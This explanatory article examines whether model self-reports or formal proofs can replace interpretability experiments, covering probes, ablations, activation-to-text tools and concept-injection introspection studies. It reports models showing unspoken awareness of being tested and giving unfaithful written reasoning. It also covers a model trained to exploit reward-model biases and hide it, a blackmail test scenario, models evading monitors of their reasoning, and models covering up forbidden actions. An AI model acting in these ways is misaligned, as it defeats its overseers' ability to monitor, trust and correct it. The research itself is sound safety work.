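# Can self-verification or formal proof replace empirical interpretability evidence about AI models?

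## What kinds of evidence are being compared?

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained AI model holds while it works on an input, and what steps it takes to arrive at an output. Its evidence is mostly experimental. Researchers run a model, record its internal activity, change some of that activity and see how the output changes. Two other sources of evidence might establish some of the same things. A model can check its own work or describe its own states, and people or machines can prove theorems about the network, because it is a mathematical function. Whether either source could replace the experiments depends on what one wants to know about the model.

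### Weights, activations and how researchers read them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction improves the output, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research announcement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes activations as long lists of numbers that come between the words a model takes in and the words it produces.

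A network small enough to write on one line shows the difference. Let it take a number x and return

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1).

The weights are 2 and −1. For x = 0.8, the network computes the activation 0.6 and outputs it. For x = 0.3, it computes −0.4, which the last step turns into 0. A large language model chains billions of steps not much more complicated than this one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a model's weights exactly, can compute its output for any input and can alter any number at any point in the calculation, yet still do not understand the model. They therefore describe interpretability as a strange science, one that studies formal objects, like those of algebra, with the methods of a naturalist.

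Much of the work consists of looking for representations. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network may use. The usual instrument for finding one is a probe, a simple model trained to read a given piece of information from another model's activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for the difference between testing and real use out of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the text asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation; one version ends with the answer yes, the other with no. Subtracting the average activations of one kind from those of the other gives a direction in the space of activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed a similar recipe with 16 pairs of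 prompts, which announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. With a(·) for the activations at the end of a prompt, their probe is

v = average over the pairs of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

score of a new prompt x = a(x) · v / |v|

A high score means that the prompt resembles deployment, the field's word for real use, and a low score that it resembles a test.

A probe finds information that is present in a network. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing, removing or swapping activations or weights and observing the effects. Removing a component is called ablation, copying activations from one run into another is patching, and adding a direction such as v while the model generates text is steering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that even a clear effect may fit several accounts of what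 the component does.

Researchers also use these tools to support larger claims. A circuit, for example, is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a group of attention heads that together pick out the indirect object of a clause. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Because the original components can be hard to read, researchers also train replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate part of the model in a more readable form. They then interpret the imitation instead of the original. An interpretation is faithful if it matches the computation that the model performs.

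### Proofs, and what they are proofs of

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that software has to do it. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the source of the proof. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does this checking. Kernels can have bugs too, and discoveries of them spiked briefly in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) therefore recommends running a proof through several independent checkers.

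This arrangement can be relied on even for proofs too long for people to check by hand. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct within a day, too little time for anyone to read it all. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two further tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had carefully vetted that statement.

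The experts vetted the specification, the exact mathematical statement of the property that a proof is to establish. A checker cannot judge whether a specification captures what people meant by it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a small example. Two lines of code state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though no proof of it will pass. A true statement of the wrong thing is easier to miss. For about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

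Formal verification uses the same methods to prove that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For the one-line network above, the specification might be that the output lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and replacing negative values with 0 leaves a number between 0 and 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could only sample.

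Mechanistic estimates of a model's behaviour fall between proof and testing. They are deduced from the model's weights without running it on sample inputs, but they don't offer as strong a guarantee as a proof.

### Three things called self-verification

Self-verification is any check that a model performs on itself. The word covers activities that have little in common.

A model may recheck its answers, for example by going back over a long multiplication and correcting a digit. This check provides evidence about whether the multiplication is correct, but it does not show how the model arrived at the result.

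A model can also give self-reports, which are statements about its own states, preferences or computations, such as its answer when a user asks whether it thinks the conversation is a test. A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model does or computes. It is grounded if, in addition, the state it describes caused the report. For example, a model might have a fixed habit of answering yes when asked about a test. Its answer is accurate whenever it does represent the conversation as a test, but the answer is not grounded because the habit produced it.

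A model may also prove a claim about its output or its own network and submit the proof to a checker. The Riemann proof is an example of a proof about output. Because the check doesn't depend on how the model produced the proof, it can confirm the theorem even if the model is unreliable, but it gives no information about what happened inside the model. A proof about the network itself would need a specification that mentions the network.

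### Four claims about a model

People who ask for evidence about a model may want it to establish any of four claims, and the differences between these claims matter.

One kind of claim is that the output stays within limits for every input in a set. The proof above established a claim of this kind. Another is that the model performs well on average, which is what most benchmarks measure. If all values of x between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average output of the one-line network is 1/4. A model can perform well on average and still produce terrible outputs for a few inputs. A limit that holds for every input may also be too loose to imply that the model performs well on any of them.

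A claim about mechanism says how the model gets its result. Consider a second network,

g(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.5).

It returns the same output as f for every x, but it computes that output by adding two equal halves, whereas f takes a single step. A statement about outputs alone cannot distinguish the two functions, even if it is proved for all inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation and a model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, in which their intermediate steps also match.

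The remaining claim is that the model represents a certain thing, such as the fact that it is being tested. This matters because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in deployment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt earlier work in philosophy to give three criteria for a representation. First, the activations must carry the information, so that a probe can read it. Second, the model must use the information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so patching the information into a run where it is false should make the model err accordingly. For example, if the information is that the model is under test, patching it into an ordinary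 conversation should make the model act as though it were being tested.

The experiments of Heidari and colleagues meet some of these criteria better than others. They studied six models whose weights anyone can download. In each model, at the best layer, the probe ranked a test prompt and a real-use prompt in the right order more than 70 percent of the time, so the model's activations carry information about which prompts are tests. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 read each model's answers to test prompts and score from 0 to 3 how far the text showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers scored 0, though these scores cover only spontaneous remarks, since nobody had asked the models for a self-report. Steering towards the test end of the direction raised the average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, which is some evidence that the direction influences what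 the models write. The increase is hardly evidence of misrepresentation, because the steered prompts came from a benchmark and the models really were being tested.

It is also unclear what such a direction represents. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a standard probe flagged 94.5 percent of real users' prompts as tests after they were rewritten in benchmark format. The figure fell to 7.2 percent when the probe's training examples separated format from purpose.

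*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. Auditors used it before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which, in the paper's words, Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. A separately trained copy of the model produces the text from the activations, so the text counts as interpretability evidence rather than a self-report.

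### Conditions for a substitute

For one kind of evidence to replace another, three conditions have to hold.

Self-verification or formal proof can replace empirical interpretability evidence only if it supports the same claim. Even a proof that a model's outputs stay within limits on every test prompt does not show whether the model internally represents the test, and neither does rechecking its answers.

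A self-report must be at least as reliable as the evidence it would replace, but that evidence can be weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a trial of ten probes on a model built for studying awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express in its text. The best probe ranked pairs of cases correctly about 66 percent of the time (the median over four benchmarks), compared with 50 percent for guessing. A self-report would not need to be very good to beat that, but it would have to be good in the situations where the answer matters. A model that behaves differently when tested may also answer differently in those situations.

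Finally, the substitute must not rest on the evidence it would replace. Suppose someone proves that the score along the direction v stays below a threshold for every prompt in some set. Even if the theorem is beyond doubt, it is relevant to testing only because experiments linked v with testing, so it cannot make those experiments unnecessary. Self-reports have the same problem if researchers come to trust them by comparing them with probes, though here the dependence is a matter of degree. One round of probing might calibrate a self-report well enough to make many later probes unnecessary, but the calibration could stop being valid whenever the model changed.

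Evidence that fails one of these conditions may still be worth having. It supplements the interpretability evidence without replacing it.

### Why anyone wants one

Reading a model's internals is laborious, covers only part of what the model does, and can go wrong. Two leading teams have scaled back their ambitions. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work that should help within about 6 to 18 months. Some researchers think full understanding is nearer than these shifts suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire,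 Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

Lindsey does not propose doing without evidence from model internals either. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text are likely to catch less, which makes it more important to examine the internals too.

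Formal proofs have become much faster to produce. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Neither theorem is about neural networks, but this speed makes formal proof a more tempting alternative to empirical interpretability evidence.

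There are roughly four views on which evidence to use. Some people would rely on proofs for assurance, because a theorem covers inputs that no experiment has tested. Others would rely on self-reports, because a model may have access to its own states that outsiders lack. A more conservative group insists on empirical study for any claim about mechanisms and representations, a view that fits best with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's picture of interpretability as a natural science. A fourth group would combine the sources, using each for the claims it can support.

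## How much does reading a model's internals establish?

The standard for a substitute for interpretability experiments depends on how much those experiments establish, and they often don't settle a claim. They can show fairly easily that a model's activations contain some piece of information. It is harder to show that the model uses the information, and harder still to show how it turns the information into behaviour.

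### From a probe to a mechanism

A probe can be useful without explaining anything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it. The probes are efficient enough to detect cheating in real time. Detection only requires that the signal reliably appear when a model cheats and stay absent otherwise, whether or not it helps cause the cheating.

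Anyone who wants to know why the model cheats needs to know whether it uses the information a probe detects. The probe cannot show this, because networks carry a lot of information that they never use. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode properties of language that their training task did not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

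Interventions get closer to an answer, but they can make a component look more or less necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their singing at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently soon recover their song. The brief silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, which made the region look more necessary than it was. The opposite error can occur in language models. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when they ablated attention heads, later parts of the network partly compensated, by an amount that varied across inputs. A small effect may therefore mean either that a head does little or that other components compensated for its loss.

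Even so, interventions can reveal things that a model's outputs don't show. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. By comparing individual neurons before and after the training, they found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though low scores on a test of that knowledge would suggest it was gone. They also found that single neurons steer a model about as well as directions learned by training, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

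To explain a mechanism, researchers must establish what each part does and how the parts depend on one another, as well as which parts matter. This usually takes several interventions chosen to distinguish between competing explanations. Hu and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues (2016) did this for a region of the mouse brain that is active before a planned movement. When they briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. Apparently, either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

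### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

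*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. The equivalent of the salmon here is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any mechanism a method finds in it for a task is spurious. The paper's own example uses BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this to some extent.

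A standard correction for multiple tests should remove correlations that arise by chance. Other results are harder to dismiss because the effect is well above chance, even though it is no larger than in a network with random weights. Such a network still preserves much of the information in its input. A sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

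The studies that the paper cites cover most of the field's methods:

- Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can still look plausible after someone randomises the model's weights.
- Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered information with high accuracy by probing randomised embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or sentences.
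- Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random networks and obtained features that seemed interpretable.
- Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks.
- Sutter and colleagues (2025) obtained explanations of random networks with causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to the steps of a simpler algorithm and checks the match by intervening.

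The last two results matter most here because interventions were supposed to fix the weaknesses of probes. A positive result is weak evidence until researchers know how often the same method gives one when there is nothing to find, though none of this shows that published findings about trained models are false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives. In the simplest version, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to, say, 20 copies with random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of scoring higher than all 20 copies. For probes, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the remaining effects. It also takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining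 the model.

Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, though. Beating them shows that training put something into the network, but not that the researcher has named it correctly. The probe that Devbunova examined, which was meant to detect testing, might well have beaten every random network, yet it responded largely to the format of the prompts. A comparison that separated the prompts' format from their purpose revealed this. The paper therefore recommends choosing comparisons that suit the claim, such as shuffled labels, partly trained copies of the model, or copies with only one block of weights randomised.

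### When several explanations fit

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the observations it allows single out one answer. Suppose a network computes the same number twice,

u = max(0, 2x − 1) and v = max(0, 2x − 1),

and returns whichever is larger. A researcher wants the smallest circuit that produces the output, and tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to zero. With v at zero, u alone gives the right output for every x, so u passes. With u at zero, v passes too. The two circuits are equally small and equally faithful by this test, and further inputs will never separate them. A researcher who instead ablates one component at a time will see no change from either, and may conclude that neither matters.

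*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy is to run more discriminating tests. For example, when x = 0.8, u and v are both 0.6. A second network might return u unless u is zero, in which case it returns v. Ablating u, v or both has the same effect on the two networks. But if u is set to 0.2 and v is left alone, the original returns 0.6 and the second returns 0.2.

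Probes and sparse autoencoders are often underspecified, meaning that many different explanations fit the same recorded activations. The usual remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by using only very simple probes. This does not always settle the choice, because two explanations that fit equally well can also be equally simple.

The paper puts both problems into one formula. A researcher chooses a set of questions to ask about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. The error of an explanation e is then

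L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts).

The best explanation is the one with the smallest error, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation has that error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the example, circuits u and v both have zero error. When explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of just the one the method happened to return.

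Some researchers hold that a network really does implement one particular algorithm. They may be right, but they still need evidence to show which one. Others care only whether an explanation is useful. For them a tie between explanations is often harmless, since an alarm could read either u or v and work equally well. But the tie matters if they want to remove a dangerous behaviour, because deleting u would achieve nothing while v remained.

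### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text, avoid some of this difficulty because they describe only what a model represents at one point, not how the model computes it.

The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses three copies of a model. One copy stays as it is and supplies the activations. Another, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The last, the reconstructor, receives only that text and has to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, V(h) the text and R(V(h)) the reconstruction, training reduces

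error = average of |h − R(V(h))|².

The researchers then compare this error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − error / error of guessing the average.

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text captured much but not all of the variation in the activations.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage, and they acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases. The two copies might also have developed a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the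 score seems to depend mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the rhyme with "rabbit". The text describing the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense, but the result is evidence that the representation influences the rhyme.

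### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

One case from the audit before the model's release shows how the researchers checked what they read from its internals. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the text read from the internals referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. The check is convincing because the text led them to something outside the model that they could verify.

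In the other case, the model had to do a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much the features of a replacement network contribute to an output, also supported this account.

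Unspoken awareness of a test is harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the text decoded from its internals included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

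Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed how likely the model was to suspect a test and checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions changed accordingly. They took 50 random points in each response, had the verbaliser describe the activations there, and counted the response as aware if at least one description referred to a test. An automated grader judged whether descriptions did so, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

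| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations; on 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test |
| Steering towards or away from awareness of a test | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

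Anthropic's figures are 16 percent in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In a separate sample of 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

These results agree well, but format could also explain them. Rewriting an exam question as a chatty request removes both the benchmark format and the reason to suspect a test. The grader was designed to ignore descriptions that merely mentioned format, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The percentages also don't measure the model's confidence. In the blackmail scenario, the method found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the method sampled only 50 points in a response of several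 thousand words or word fragments.

The researchers concede that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work as well. They prefer their method because a model answering the question could look back over the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that the verbaliser has less room for new inferences because it receives only one activation.

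An auditing benchmark tested whether the text tool was useful in practice. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered this motive. According to Anthropic, auditors with the text tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but auditors with the text tool still failed at least 85 percent of the time. When auditors could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, searching worked well by itself and the text tool added nothing.

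### Invented details and changed priorities

The most serious limitation is that the text can be wrong. For the verse about the carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training even as reconstruction improved. These checks cover only claims about the prompt, which anyone can compare with the prompt itself. Claims about the model's reasoning matter most to an auditor, but there is no original text to check them against.

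The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. It may also miss information that it cannot put into words, such as the particular input that triggers a backdoor (a hidden behaviour). It writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, so covering even one long transcript in full takes too much compute to be practical.

Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on tools of this kind. In the December 2026 update on its priorities, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. There is also practical demand for such translations, because Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what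 the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Cammarata disputes that the difficulty lies in the networks themselves. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. If that holds for language models, researchers could study neurons directly and rely less on replacement networks. They would still have to establish what each neuron contributes and how the neurons work together.

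Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

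## Can a model accurately report what happens inside it?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit exactly. Together the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school.

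That explanation would not make a reader suspicious, because the school method is correct and gives the right answer. Claude's training text must have contained many descriptions of that method, but it isn't what the researchers found in the network. Although their account came from a replacement network and could be wrong in places, it at least drew on Claude's activations, and nothing suggests that Claude's explanation did. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites the study to show that models can misdescribe how they calculate, then asks whether they can report anything about their internal states accurately.

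### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more closely tied to the computation than an explanation written afterwards, because each word becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that works through a long sum in writing may use the intermediate results it wrote to reach the answer.

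A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to pick (A) on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than before. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested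 before it had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal a plan to cheat if the model writes the plan down, but it is becoming weaker evidence that the model computed nothing else important.

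### Putting a known state into a model

To check a model's self-report, researchers need to know what state the model is in, and usually they don't. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection.

The first step is to find a pattern of activations for a concept c, using the same kind of subtraction that produces probes for awareness of a test. With a(·) for the activations just before the model replies, the pattern is

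v(c) = a("Tell me about c") − average over other words w of a("Tell me about w")

He then told the model, in a different prompt, that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added this pattern to the activations at one layer, replacing h with h + α · v(c), where α sets the injection strength. The prompt is the same whether or not he injects anything, so the model cannot get the answer from the text. In one example, Lindsey injected a pattern made from the difference between text in capitals and ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting.

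Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded in the state it describes.
- The influence is internal. A model that writes about bread for three sentences and then concludes that it is thinking about bread has only read its own output.
- The report comes from a representation of the state as a state. A model that feels pushed towards the word "love" may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

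The fourth is the hardest to establish, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. Asking the model whether it has an injected thought tests this indirectly, because the concept of bread would not by itself lead the model to say "yes".

He tested nine Claude models, using 50 randomly chosen words as concepts, and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength, with the concept injected about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

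So most trials failed, even for one of the two best models, which usually answered that it detected no injected thought. With the concept of the ocean injected, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection clearly affected the wording of this answer, even though the model reported not detecting it. Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept instead of answering the question.

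Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more inclined to say yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model says yes only because that is the quickest way to start talking about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate barely changed, at 18 percent of 50 trials. Success did depend on his explaining the experiment. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

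Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a grounded report can be false. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations as well as the text, which is what grounding requires. But the answer was false, because Claude had never chosen the word and was responding to a state that normally accompanies an intention but that Lindsey had injected.

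### Models that answer no

A model may also detect an injection internally and still answer no when asked about it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then stopped injecting and asked the model about it. The model had to rely on what remained in its stored activations, because the injection was over and the fixed text contained no strange output that could reveal it.

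By default, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent after an injection. The last two or three layers then lowered it again.

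The researchers also tried adding a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier text persists inside such a model and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of a yes answer rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

Other results in the study don't fit well with the idea that the model needed to learn how introspection could work. The highest accuracy, 84 percent on average over trials with and without an injection, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, combined with meaningless filler text. The document also worked at least as well when the question wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from another company, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. A self-report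 that changes this much with irrelevant features of the prompt is hard to calibrate, even if the information behind it is real.

The choice of comparison questions also matters. Injections hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise for questions about the injection was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the confusing questions shifted more than those did.

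### Does a self-report add anything to the prompt?

To be useful, a model's self-report should contain something that an outsider, such as an auditor, could not work out from the model's input. Philosophers call this privileged access.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that some apparent successes at introspection don't require access to the model's internal states. They re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it read short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. Ji-An and colleagues sorted the descriptions into two groups by those activations, showed the model some descriptions with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, apparently by drawing on knowledge of its own activations.

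But the groups also reflected what the descriptions meant, so the model could have learned to classify them by meaning. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word embeddings that enter the network's first layer. In one version of the task, these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another, the researchers shuffled the labels before training the probe that defined the groups, so the groups still depended on the activations but no longer on the meaning. The model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

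They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to predict how strongly they favoured a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. For Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", classified the strength of the remembered fact correctly, out of three classes, 57 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the model itself.

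An earlier paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), compared what models said about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities they actually assigned. If a model has privileged access to its own internal state, its statements should match its own probabilities better than those of similar models, but the grammar experiment gave no clear evidence of this. Binder and colleagues did find a similar advantage when they tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour. It did so better than a second model trained on that behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's models were specially trained for the task and might have predicted their answers by simulating them, without inspecting any internal state.

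This objection does not apply to concept injection. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, because the input is identical with and without the injection. They object to it on other grounds.

### Tampering and strange prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a "yes" could mean either that the model detected a change to its activations or only that it detected something odd. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

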